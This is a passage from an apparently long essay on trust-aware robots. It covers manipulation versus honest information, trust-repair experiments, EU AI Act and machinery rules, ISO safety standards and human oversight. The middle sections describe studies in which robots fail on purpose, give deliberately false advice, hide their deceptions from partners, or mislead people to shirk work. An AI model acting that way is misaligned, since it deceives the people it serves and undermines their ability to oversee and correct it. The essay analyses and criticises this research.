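Chen's and Mangalindan's planners both assume the robot's success rates are known. In the experiments they were, because the researchers had set them. Outside a laboratory, someone has to estimate these rates, and a trust-aware robot will adjust people's trust to match the estimates, even if the estimates are wrong.

Suppose the table-clearing robot is programmed as if it could pick up a glass every time, when it actually drops nine out of ten. It starts with the bottles and the can, following the trust-POMDP's policy, and picks them all up. The person's trust rises from the low level in the earlier example to the high one, so her chance of letting the robot take the glass rises from 14% to 86%. Since each attempt loses 7.8 points on average, the expected loss rises from about 1.1 points to 6.7. The robot has made an accident about six times as likely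 by building trust that its handling of glasses doesn't justify.

The robot did succeed with the bottles, but that was little evidence that it could handle glasses, and the person had no easy way to notice this. A robot that never tried to build trust might have reached for the glass first, while she was still wary enough to stop it.

The opposite error leaves a capable robot underused. If the robot can pick up a glass reliably but its software assumes a 10% success rate, the deliberate-failure policy may lead it to fail with bottles on purpose so that the person takes the glass. The team then loses points for both the bottles and the glass, and the robot has made the person trust it too little.

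For the robot that asks for help, a smaller error is enough to matter. If its success rate with hard objects is 60% instead of the assumed 75%, an uninterrupted attempt earns an average of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 points. A supervisor with high trust lets it continue 94% of the time, so trying alone earns about 0.19 points on average, while asking would earn 1. Over 20 hard objects, the robot would score about 16 points less by trying alone than by asking, which is slightly more than its advantage in the experiment.

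That assumes the supervisor's trust stays high. But she would see the extra failures and begin to interrupt, and the robot would respond by asking for help more often. Her judgement would partly correct the robot's mistake. This works for a failure like dropping groceries, which is easy to notice and does little harm, but it is little help when the first visible failure is a crash. The Ford in Philadelphia did not recognise the stopped Elantra in time, so a trust-aware planner relying on the same sensors would have had no reason to make the driver more wary.

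Chen and colleagues suggest treating the robot's ability as another part of the state, which would let the robot revise its estimate as it works. But this would take many attempts. If a robot succeeds with hard objects 75% of the time, its measured success rate after 20 of them would typically be off by about ten percentage points, so the robot would be difficult to distinguish from one that succeeds 60% of the time. A single car could never collect enough evidence about failures that happen once in many thousands of miles.

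## When changing a person's trust becomes manipulation

A robot that misjudges its own abilities can lead people to trust it wrongly, even if its designers meant well. Even when it judges its abilities correctly, it can wrong people by changing their trust in ways they would object to if they knew. For example, the simulated arm dropped bottles on purpose so that the person would take the wine glass.

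### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A robot informs a person when it gives her true and relevant evidence about what it can do and lets her decide how far to trust it. It persuades her when it openly argues for a conclusion and she can examine its reasons and reject them. For example, it might argue that it should carry the tray because it has carried 400 without a spill. It manipulates her when it changes her trust using a method that would work much less well if she understood it.

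Changing a person's trust is manipulation if the method works only when she doesn't know its purpose. For example, a robot might deliberately fumble a wine glass so that someone trusts it less. This is manipulation because it works only while she thinks the fumble was an accident, even if she ends up with an accurate view of how well the robot grips wine glasses. A warning chime in a car also influences a driver without giving her an argument, but it isn't manipulation because it works just as well when she knows what it is for.

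| Act | It informs when | It manipulates when |
|---|---|---|
| Showing uncertainty | The figure matches the robot's record at this task | The robot exaggerates its doubts so that someone steps in, or hides them so that she doesn't |
| Explaining a failure | The robot gives the real cause | The robot invents a cause, or implies a repair that nobody has made |
| Denying a failure | Something else was at fault | The robot was at fault |
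| Failing on purpose | The robot announces a demonstration | The person takes the failure for an accident |

A robot can also mislead a person without saying anything false, for example by picking up bottles to win her trust before it reaches for a glass. If the robot is good with glasses, it could explain that it is starting with easy objects so that she can see how it works, and she would probably still trust it. If it usually drops glasses, starting with bottles wins her trust only as long as she doesn't think about why the robot chose that order.

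### What restores trust after a failure

Most experiments on trust repair measure whether a message raises trust, not whether trust should rise. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* shows how much this matters. The researchers recruited 19 people online to deliver medicine in a simulated hospital and analysed data from 16 of them. In each of 60 trials, a participant either sent a robot to make the delivery alone or drove it by hand. The robots succeeded in 75% of the deliveries they attempted alone.

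After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation (it had mixed up the room numbers), gave a long one (a smudge had confused its cameras, and a staff member had cleaned the lens), apologized and made a promise, or denied fault by blaming the room information or an absent recipient. The researchers then fitted a model in which trust is either high or low.

| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
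|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| Robot failed and denied fault | 88% | 0% |
| Robot failed and explained briefly | 83% | 0% |
| Robot failed and explained at length | 74% | 10% |
| Robot failed, apologised and promised to improve | 67% | 4% |

Denial best prevented a loss of trust, and a long explanation best restored trust that was already low. One successful delivery restored trust about twice as often as the best message did. The researchers advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but see nothing wrong with a truthful denial.

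The estimates are rough. Sixteen people completing 60 trials each would have seen at most about 240 failures, or 60 for each kind of message, so the 10% recovery rate is based on no more than about six cases. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show that any message worked better than none.

A more serious problem is that, by the researchers' own scoring, the messages that protected trust kept people choosing the option that earned fewer points on average. A participant earned 50 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 if it failed, and earned 30 for driving it by hand. Sending the robot alone therefore earned an average of 12.5 points (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100), and the robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for that to be the better choice. People with high trust sent it alone on every simple delivery, and people with low trust on about half. The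 score did not count the effort of driving by hand.

People also seem to reward a robot for admitting failure more than for the information it gives. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or carried on as if it were holding a piece it had failed to grip. Afterwards it ignored the failure, admitted vaguely that "something might have gone wrong", or named the fault and, where necessary, corrected it. Both kinds of admission included an apology.

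When the robot misplaced or dropped a puzzle piece, people trusted it more if it admitted the failure, and a vague admission raised trust about as much as a full one. When the robot froze, everyone could see when the freeze had ended, and admitting it made no significant difference to trust. After a vague admission, a person knows to check the puzzle, but she can hardly predict the next failure any better.

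A robot's expressions can raise trust while giving people even less information. In Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues' (2025) *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a four-legged robot fetched foam bricks for 30 students and counted the remaining stock. Average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after a successful delivery and 57.0 after a failed one. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust recovered 38% of its loss.

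Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered most, but ratings of its competence also rose, from the low 50s to the low 60s, even though the robot had only apologised in between. Every participant received the apology, so some of the rise may have come from the passage of time. The five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted it less after the first apology, and several of the sceptics said they wanted it to fix the problem instead. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to test apologies that include a joke, which they expect to help after small errors and perhaps backfire after serious ones.

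The best evidence that honest explanations can repair trust comes from a case in which the robot had done nothing wrong. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that, halfway through, refused to help. It told half of them only that it was busy and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building, which was true in the game. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end, trust had recovered to 6.21 among players given no reason and 7.89 among those given one.

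Here the explanation corrected a mistake about the robot's motives, so the trust it restored was deserved. But the players could not see the person the robot was helping, so the same explanation would presumably have worked just as well if it had been false.

People have some protection against a robot that uses words to regain trust instead of performing better. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as failures accumulated, and a broken promise lowered trust more than a simpler repair would have. Denial sometimes did worse than no repair, contrary to the delivery result. This protection depends on people seeing repeated failures, which they rarely do with a car or a medicine reminder.

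### Robots that learn to mislead

A robot can deceive people even if nobody programs it to. In Guo, Shi and Yang's (2021) *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, a simulated robot scans 15 sites for threats and recommends whether a person should put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. The robot loses points when she wastes time or gets hurt. The researchers modelled two ways she might respond when she distrusts it. Under the "disuse" model, she ignores its advice and decides for herself. Under the "reverse psychology" model, she does the opposite of what it recommends.

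Suppose her trust is 20%, which in the reverse psychology model is also the chance that she follows the advice. When the robot detects a threat, she wears the gear 20% of the time if the robot recommends it and 80% of the time if the robot advises against it. A robot that plans only for points will therefore give false advice. When she finds the threat and realises the advice was wrong, her trust falls further, so false advice becomes even more likely to make her wear the gear next time.

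The robot may even prefer distrust to trust. In the model, a failure counts twice as much as a success, so a robot that starts at about 50% can become reliably distrusted faster than reliably trusted. Under the disuse model, false advice didn't benefit the robot, and it gave none.

Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this manipulation by giving the robot a bonus for advice that turned out to be right. The bonus started at about 30 points and shrank to almost nothing by the last site. It removed most of the manipulation, but the robot still misled a distrustful person near the end of the mission, when it had little future trust to gain. In one set of runs that began with trust at 33%, final trust was 35% with the bonus and 22% without it, but the team's average score was lower with the bonus (−833, compared with −768).

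*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) built on this work with a robot that also reasons about what its partner believes. The robot and a simulated person play the card game Cheat against an opponent, who lays cards face down and may lie about them. The robot knows whether the opponent has lied and advises its partner whether to challenge. The partner finds out whether the advice was good only if she challenges, because otherwise the cards stay face down.

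The researchers compared a robot rewarded only for the team's cards with the ToP-ToM robot, which also received a reward for trust whenever its partner's trust was low.

| Successful uses of reverse psychology | Cards only | ToP-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent cheated, so the partner could discover the false advice | 3,484 | 192 |
| Opponent was honest, so the false advice stayed hidden | 454 | 1,468 |

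The total number of deceptions fell by 58%, but the share that the partner could never discover rose from 12% to 88%. Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance, because the hidden deceptions help the team without damaging trust. From the partner's point of view, the robot mainly became better at hiding its deception. It also became less useful to her. When her trust was low, she made the right decision 42% of the time, compared with 73% with the robot whose only goal was cards and 53% with one that gave random advice.

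Both remedies reward the robot for being trusted, and it can earn that reward either by no longer lying or by hiding its lies. A rule against giving advice that contradicts the robot's own estimate would address the deception directly. This rule would be easy to write in these simulations, because the robot always has an estimate to compare with its advice.

Neither study involved real people, and the simulated people used reverse psychology because the researchers had built that behavior into them. If real people ignore a robot they distrust, the manipulation is also bad for the team. In Guo and colleagues' simulations with low initial trust, a robot that wrongly expected reverse psychology scored −809, while one that correctly expected people to decide for themselves scored −711.

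### The case for steering trust towards the truth

A defender of trust-aware robots can accept all this and still argue that steering is sometimes right. The argument runs as follows.

1. People make harmful decisions when their trust doesn't match what a robot can do.
2. The robot knows how reliable it is, so it can tell which way their trust should move.
3. They would agree to the steering if someone explained it to them.
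4. Honest means would not correct their trust as well.
5. Whoever runs the robot wants what is good for the people using it.
6. The robot may therefore steer their trust, even in ways they don't notice, when this makes it more accurate.

The drivers and evacuees in earlier sections support the opening premise. The others are harder to defend.

A hospital robot with thousands of logged deliveries has better data on its own reliability than a nurse on her first day. But it has no such data on rare failures, and steering people covertly also hides the robot's mistakes from them. If it displayed its success rate instead, a nurse who had seen it fail more often than that could object.

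Steering a person's trust can also make it more accurate for one task and less accurate for another. After the robot arm drops bottles on purpose, the person is right to keep it away from the glass but wrong to think it can't handle bottles. Chen and colleagues treat trust as a single number but acknowledge that separate values for different functions might be more accurate.

People agree to some deceptions in advance. Office workers accept unannounced fire drills, and trainee pilots know that an instructor will fake an engine failure. A technician might similarly agree to let his robot sometimes fake a fault to keep him alert, but he might then mistake a real fault for a fake one and respond too slowly. Chen and colleagues' planner assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, so asking for their consent would undermine the method.

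Disclosure can also reduce trust. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) tested a display that a vehicle uses to communicate with people outside it. Participants who had been told that it might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it did. This suggests that designers can't assume people would agree to be deceived, although lower trust isn't the same as refusal.

An honest request could score higher than deliberate failure. Suppose the table-clearing arm could speak and asked the person to take the glass. If she did so and let it clear everything else, the team would score 0.9 points for the bottles and 2 for the can, or 2.9 in total. The deliberate-failure policy averaged −1.36. If she ignored the request, the team would score 7.8 points less on average, so asking would score higher than deliberate failure unless she ignored the request more than about 55% of the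 time.

The best defense of staging a failure is that people do ignore what machines tell them, and may learn more from experience than from a warning. But a robot can provide that experience openly, by announcing a demonstration and then dropping a plastic cup. More accurate beliefs need not reduce trust, either. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a planner that calibrated what the robot and the person believed about each other's intentions and abilities improved both teamwork and trust. None of these experiments compared a staged failure with a plain warning, so they don't show whether experience teaches people more.

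*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how a robot can benefit from misleading a person when their interests differ. In its example, a robot and a person setting a table both want plates on it, but each would rather the other carried them. The robot can carry two at a time but brings only one, so the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches two herself. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, hers falls from 4 to 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. In one version of the example, a person who considered that the robot might be trying to influence her was not fooled.

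Ten people also faced a scripted version of this behaviour while balancing a virtual pendulum with a robot's help. The robot began by pushing the pendulum off balance so that they would take over. They did more of the work than when the robot simply helped, and the pendulum stayed upright for less time. They also tended to doubt that the robot's goal was to keep it upright, although it was. They still felt about as sure that they understood the robot's goals as when it simply helped.

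Losey and Sadigh suggest using such methods in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much deprives a patient of exercise. A patient may well want the exercise, so the interests could match here. They match less well when a company sells hands-free driving by subscription and loses money each time a driver decides to steer for herself. The software that lowers excessive trust can also raise trust that is already too high, and the driver cannot tell which it is doing.

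The argument therefore works best when people have agreed in advance to have their trust influenced, the robot's record is well known, and its owner gains nothing from people's mistakes. Training comes closest to meeting these conditions, and an instructor can usually be open about the method.

### The technician and the woman with dementia

A technician who operates a robot in a nuclear plant can learn how its trust estimator works, read its log and complain about errors. His employer can stage faults on a mock-up, where a slow response hurts nobody, and discuss them with him afterwards. Since he can understand an honest warning, there is little excuse for having the robot mislead him on the job. His consent isn't entirely free, because he may worry that refusing would hurt his career.

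The case for steering someone's trust looks stronger when she has dementia, because honest information often fails. A success rate may mean nothing to her, and she may forget a morning warning by noon. Suppose she keeps leaning on a wheeled robot that can't support her weight. No explanation would make her wary of it, but a staged wobble might, if she can still form the habit.

But the other premises are weaker in her case. She can't give lasting consent, and her daughter's agreement doesn't mean that she understands what the robot is doing. She is less likely to notice if the steering goes wrong, and the wobble could frighten her or make her fall. The robot could instead tell her to use the rail each time she reaches for it, which is honest and doesn't require her to remember anything. Her family could also choose a sturdier robot, so that she would be right to trust it.

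### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned three practices that relate to trust. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) summarise them. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the system also distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The robot arm that drops bottles is deceptive and changes what people do, but a few dropped bottles are unlikely to count as significant harm. A robot that falsely denied giving out the wrong medicine, so that a patient kept relying on it, would be much more likely to fall under the ban.

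A separate ban, with the same conditions about behaviour and harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The Commission's summary doesn't require deception for this ban. A care robot might break the rule by pressing a confused man to depend on it, even if everything it told him was true. The system has to exploit the vulnerability, so a person's old age alone doesn't trigger the ban.

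The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ban covers emotions or intentions inferred from biometric data, but not physical states such as pain or tiredness. For example, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, a system may detect that someone is smiling, but concluding that she is happy counts as emotion recognition.

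Estimating a worker's trust from her heartbeat and sweating probably falls under this rule, unless an exception applies. The doubt is whether trust counts as an emotion or an intention. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is close to an intention. If trust is only the worker's estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed, an employer could argue that it is neither. That argument would be weaker if the software worked by detecting fear or stress.

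Whether the ban applies depends as much on the source of the data as on the definition. A system that estimates trust from how often a worker takes over from a robot uses no biometric data, so the ban should not apply. Body sensors improved the estimates only modestly in the block-stacking experiment, so an employer might avoid most of the legal doubt by leaving them out, while losing little accuracy. A camera that checks whether a lorry driver is drowsy also seems to be allowed, because tiredness isn't an emotion.

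The safety exception could cover a system that estimates a crane operator's trust in the automatic controls and warns him when it seems too high. The exception would be harder to apply if a warehouse used such a system to make staff interrupt its robots less often, because the purpose would be to raise output. An employer who claimed the exception would also have to show that the estimates were good enough to make people safer, which small laboratory studies do not show.

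This ban does not cover private drivers or people living at home, because they are not at work or in education. The other two bans still protect them, but only against systems that meet the conditions about behaviour and harm.

### Consent and the privacy of trust data

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the AI Act allows may still be unlawful under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Trust data such as a heartbeat recording may reveal a health problem, and a record of takeovers shows which workers doubt a machine that their manager has just bought. If the manager can see this record, a cautious technician may stop intervening to avoid looking difficult, which would make the robot less safe and the trust estimate wrong.

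People can also hide their feelings by smiling on purpose despite low trust, as Wacquez and colleagues note, and workers have more reason to do this when they know they are being judged through a camera. Keeping the trust estimates from managers and deleting them after each shift would reduce the incentive. Workers would also need to know what the sensors record, what the software infers and how the robot's behaviour changes as a result, because someone who agrees to wear a heart monitor has not agreed to let a robot adjust her trust.

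A person with dementia may be able to agree to a sensor one day and not recognise it the next. A relative who decides for her can ask again whenever she seems troubled by it, and treat pulling it off as a refusal. Sensors in her home may also record her visitors and her paid aide. Because the home is the aide's workplace, using a robot to infer the aide's feelings there might be illegal, even if using it to infer the older woman's feelings is allowed.

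## Safety that does not depend on the user's trust

If a robot can hold an older woman's full weight, she can lean on it safely whether she trusts it or not. Nobody has to make it wobble on purpose to keep her cautious, or remind her to use the rail. Safety engineers try to build machines this way where they can, because then safety doesn't depend on what the user believes, remembers or notices.

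### Design before warnings

Engineers have three ways to reduce a machine's risks. Inherently safe design removes a hazard or shrinks it, for example by giving a robot arm a motor too weak to crush a hand. Protective measures, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes near, leave the hazard in place but keep it away from people. Warnings, training and manuals, which standards call "information for use", tell people about the remaining risk so they can avoid it themselves.

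The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design out hazards first, to use protective measures only for hazards they can't design out, and to use warnings only for the risks that remain.

Warnings come last in this order because they work only if a person sees, understands and believes them, remembers them at the right moment and is able to act on them. Suppose a delivery robot in a care home drives towards residents 100 times a year in a way that could knock them over. A sensor that stops it 99 times in 100 leaves one collision a year. A sign asking residents to stand aside, which they heed seven times in ten, leaves 30. If the residents have dementia and heed the sign only one time in ten, it leaves 90, while the sensor still leaves one. A robot too light and slow to knock anyone over would be safe even with a broken sensor.

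BSI, the British standards body, advises makers of care robots to give clear warnings about things like maximum weight, in words and symbols that as many people as possible can understand. These warnings are useful, but someone losing their balance will not check the weight limit before grabbing the robot.

The order has drawbacks. A robot too weak to hurt anyone cannot lift someone out of the bath. A protective measure can also create overtrust, because a resident who sees the robot stop for her every day may begin to step in front of it without looking. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In experiments, people have followed a robot that had just got lost, so a manufacturer could hardly claim that overreliance was unforeseeable.

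### Is trust calibration a safeguard or a warning?

Where a trust-aware function belongs in this order depends on what it changes. If a robot estimates that a technician is overconfident and displays a message that it can't detect wet floors, it is giving him a well-timed warning, which he still has to read and act on. If the robot halves its speed instead, it protects him even if he ignores it, so slowing down is a protective measure. Picking up bottles first so that a user will let the robot take the wine glass is neither a warning nor a protective measure, because it makes the user more willing to accept the risk without making the glass less likely to break.

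Most trust calibration is therefore a form of warning. Even slowing the robot down for people who trust it too much is a weak safeguard, because it works only when the robot estimates their trust correctly. Engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they fail. In ISO 13849, a widely used standard for safety-related controls, the second-highest grade allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The laboratory estimators described earlier misjudged people about one time in five or six. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the grades mainly cover faults in the control system, not wrong estimates of people's trust. Still, an estimator that is wrong this often is too unreliable to be a person's only protection from a heavy moving arm.

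A manufacturer that can make its robot slow down near everyone does not need to estimate how much each person trusts the robot. The estimate is useful only where slowing down for everyone would be impractical.

### What the robot standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for robots. They are voluntary, but manufacturers use them to show that their products meet legal requirements. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), applies to robots that do household tasks, assist a person's movements or carry people, unless they are medical devices. Its list of hazards includes collisions, wrong autonomous decisions and people failing to notice the robot. When it was published, researchers had no complete, internationally recognised data on how hard a robot could hit someone before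 causing pain or injury. ISO suggested that later editions might include better figures for older people.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is a draft replacement for the 2014 edition. For most hazards, it sets out requirements for safe design, then safeguards, then information for use, and finally tests to check that these work. It no longer covers robots that carry people, but it adds rules on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and treats wearable robots in more detail. The final draft entered the approval process in July 2025, but ISO had not published the new edition by June 2026, so the 2014 edition was still in force.

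Factory robots have newer rules, set out in a revision of ISO 10218 that took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition states how reliable safety functions must be, which the 2011 edition left partly implicit, and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also includes the rules for robots that share a space with workers, which were previously in a separate document. One part of the standard covers the robot and the other covers its application. This division makes sense because the same arm may be harmless with a sponge in its gripper but dangerous with a knife.

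### When an emergency stop makes a robot fall

Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe, because brakes lock its joints, but a two-legged robot may fall over. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group at the engineering body IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) give the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and weight as 66 kg, more than twice the weight of NEO. They write that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright by itself.

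An emergency stop can bring a machine to rest under power before switching it off, and engineers have long used such controlled stops. A legged robot could kneel before its power is cut. But kneeling takes time and requires a working battery and computer, which the robot may not have in an emergency. If the robot needs three seconds to kneel and its arm is pressing someone against a wall, it should release the arm immediately and keep its legs powered while it kneels. The designers have to settle such cases joint by joint, and the person who presses the stop button can't see what they decided.

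The Machinery Regulation allows for these solutions. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements. Manufacturers may omit the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk. If they include one, it must supplement other safeguards, not replace them. A loss of power must not create a hazard, a requirement that is hard to meet for a machine that needs power to stay upright.

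ISO is working on a separate standard for robots that balance actively. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 does not cover the dangers of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. In June 2026, a committee was reviewing a draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta, a company taking part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that it began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is unlikely before 2028.

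Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that restrict public access, and it excludes the special hazards of nuclear sites. It will therefore not cover NEO in a living room, and would cover only some of the dangers of a walking robot at Fukushima. The draft revision of ISO 13482 has sections on stability and power failure, so that standard will at least partly cover humanoids in homes.

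### Are older people missing from the standard?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 neglects how people and robots interact. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that people and home robots change each other's behavior, so nobody can establish that a home robot is safe by examining the robot alone.

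If a robot stops whenever someone comes within a metre, most people will walk round it. A woman with a walking frame might stop too, wait for it to move, then step backwards and fall. The robot would not have broken any limit on speed or force, because it was standing still.

Lee accepts that the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour, but argues that it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from interaction between people and robots. Lee also argues that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the working groups, so other people decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable.

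ISO has no power to enforce its standards, which is a job for governments. It has published a companion document of test methods for personal care robots, as well as guidelines for applying the standard to close contact between people and robots. The manufacturer chooses the tests based on a risk assessment. ISO's introduction to the standard explains that the hazards and the level of risk vary from robot to robot, and a test for a walking aid would be pointless for a talking doll. A fixed limit can also give false assurance, because a robot could comply with an impact force limit derived from healthy adults and still break an older woman's hip.

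The 2024 draft has sections on controlling speed and force and a mandatory annex on the performance of safety functions, so IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the interview seems to go too far in describing the revision as setting no limits. Lee's narrower point about interaction still holds, because a manufacturer that chooses its own tests could comply without ever trying the robot with someone who freezes in front of it.

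Lee's case is stronger on older people. Ten years after ISO raised the possibility of better data, the draft repeated a footnote from the 2014 edition. Under that footnote, manufacturers should consider whether figures in certain other standards, such as how fast people's bodies move towards a machine, suit elderly people and children. ISO opened the draft to comments for 12 weeks in 2024, but few nursing-home residents can have known about it. According to Novanta, the humanoid group's meetings typically last several days and bring together manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts. A frail person would find it very hard to attend. The committee could instead visit care homes, watch residents use robots, and base tests on what it sees, for example with someone who walks at half the usual speed or grabs the robot for support.

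### What a supervisor needs

When design and safeguards leave some risk, manufacturers often rely on a person to watch the robot and step in. She can do this only if she has:

- information about what the robot is doing and what it can't do
- time to understand a problem and respond
- authority to interrupt the robot without asking permission or fearing punishment
- a way of stopping it that leaves people safe.

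She needs all four at once. If each is in place in 90% of emergencies, and they fail independently, she has all four in only 66% of emergencies. The table applies these tests to Brian Marquis's Stretch robot while his wife is at the shop, and to the semi-autonomous dozers at Wilpinjong just before one hit an excavator.

| | Stretch, with Brenda out | The dozers at Wilpinjong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Very little, unless the robot sends her pictures or a log | Small camera views of most dozers, and no position for the excavator |
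| Time | Hours if Brian misses lunch, minutes if he chokes | Probably seconds |
| Authority | She can stop using the robot, but the university maintains its software | The remote operators could intervene |
| A safe stop | The robot stays upright, but Brian is left without help | Available to the operators, but not to the excavator's driver |

When a care robot stops, only the danger from the robot itself ends. Safe oversight in Brian's case would also require somebody who can reach him quickly.

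One man at Wilpinjong knew that the dozer needed to be stopped but could not stop it, and the people who could were unaware of the need. The mine later added stop devices and an automatic stop, which dealt with both problems. If a dozer reverses at two metres per second, the alert at 25 metres comes 2.5 seconds before the automatic stop at 20 metres. A person cannot be relied on to react in that time, so the mine was sensible to make the stop automatic.

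The European Union's Machinery Regulation has similar rules for autonomous mobile machines. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movements and an alert when something dangerous is about to happen. If the supervision system is off, the machine must not run. In addition to being supervised, the machine must work in an enclosed zone or have sensors that detect people, and it must carry out its safety functions itself even when the supervisor gives it orders. Manufacturers must also avoid giving operators monitoring work that requires concentrating for long periods, which was one of Bainbridge's main worries.

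### What European law requires, and when

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transition period, so the old rules cover machines that reach the market up to 19 January and the new rules cover all later ones.

Some of the Regulation's requirements bear directly on trust. Where relevant, a machine that learns and acts with some autonomy must explain to operators, in a way they understand, what it is going to do and why. This is the closest the Regulation comes to requiring calibrated trust. A robot that concealed why it started with the bottles would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Manufacturers must also prevent the machine from changing its own settings or rules where the change could be dangerous. A robot that learned to skip warnings for people who seemed cautious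 might break this rule.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and bring it to a safe stop. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover most of the four conditions, though they are vaguer about time.

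These duties were due from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, including permitted emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices |
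| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent rules for AI in machinery, within the Machinery Regulation |

The Omnibus also means that Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Cars have their own safety legislation, and the Commission is to add the AI Act's requirements to it over time.

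Whether a trust estimator counts as high-risk may depend on how its maker describes it. AI in a product can qualify if it is a safety component, but the Omnibus excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. The same software might then be a safety component if a company sells it to prevent accidents, but not if the company sells it to make the robot pleasant to work with. The law firm guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (A&O Shearman, 2026) notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety. A regulator could use that test to challenge the maker's description.

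Brenda Marquis would gain little from the rules on oversight even if she lived in Europe, because the AI Act's duties for users apply to organisations and professionals, not to private use at home. A nursing home would have to appoint a trained person with authority over a high-risk robot, but a wife supervising the same robot alone has no employer to give her training or time.

### Can every robot be safe regardless of trust?

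Some engineers and ethicists want robots to be safe regardless of how much people trust them. Trust differs between people and changes over time, and bystanders such as road workers never chose to trust the robot. A manufacturer can test a brake thousands of times before selling it, but has no way to check what every future owner will believe about the robot. These engineers and ethicists therefore consider a robot unfinished if it is safe only when its user has accurate beliefs about it.

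Others reply that some jobs are inherently dangerous. A robot strong enough to lift people can also drop or squeeze them. A robot arm inside a melted-down reactor will meet objects that nobody could have planned for, and someone has to judge whether its map is still right. Banning such robots for being imperfect can also leave people worse off. The woman who fell 18 times a year alone and seven times with a robot could fall more often without it.

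Calibrated trust matters less as robots get better. Suppose a robot misses 100 hazards in 1,000. A well-calibrated supervisor who catches nine out of ten of those prevents 90 accidents, so the robot is usable only with someone like her. If the robot misses one hazard in 1,000, she can prevent at most one accident, and she will probably be worse at catching it because she has had little reason to look. Making a good robot better is then a surer way to prevent accidents than improving her vigilance.

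Relying on a person for safety is therefore most justified when trained people do slow work with machines whose faults they see often. The reactor arm at Fukushima roughly fits this description, since operators practised on full-size mock-ups and can usually pause to look again. Hands-free driving at 75 mph is a poor fit because drivers rarely see the failures that matter and have a few seconds to respond. A manufacturer who wants to rely on the user should have to show that ordinary users notice the failures in question in the time available. If they don't, the manufacturer is left with adding a better safeguard, narrowing the task or not selling the product. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants in 1983.

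### How to tell whether a trust-aware function helps

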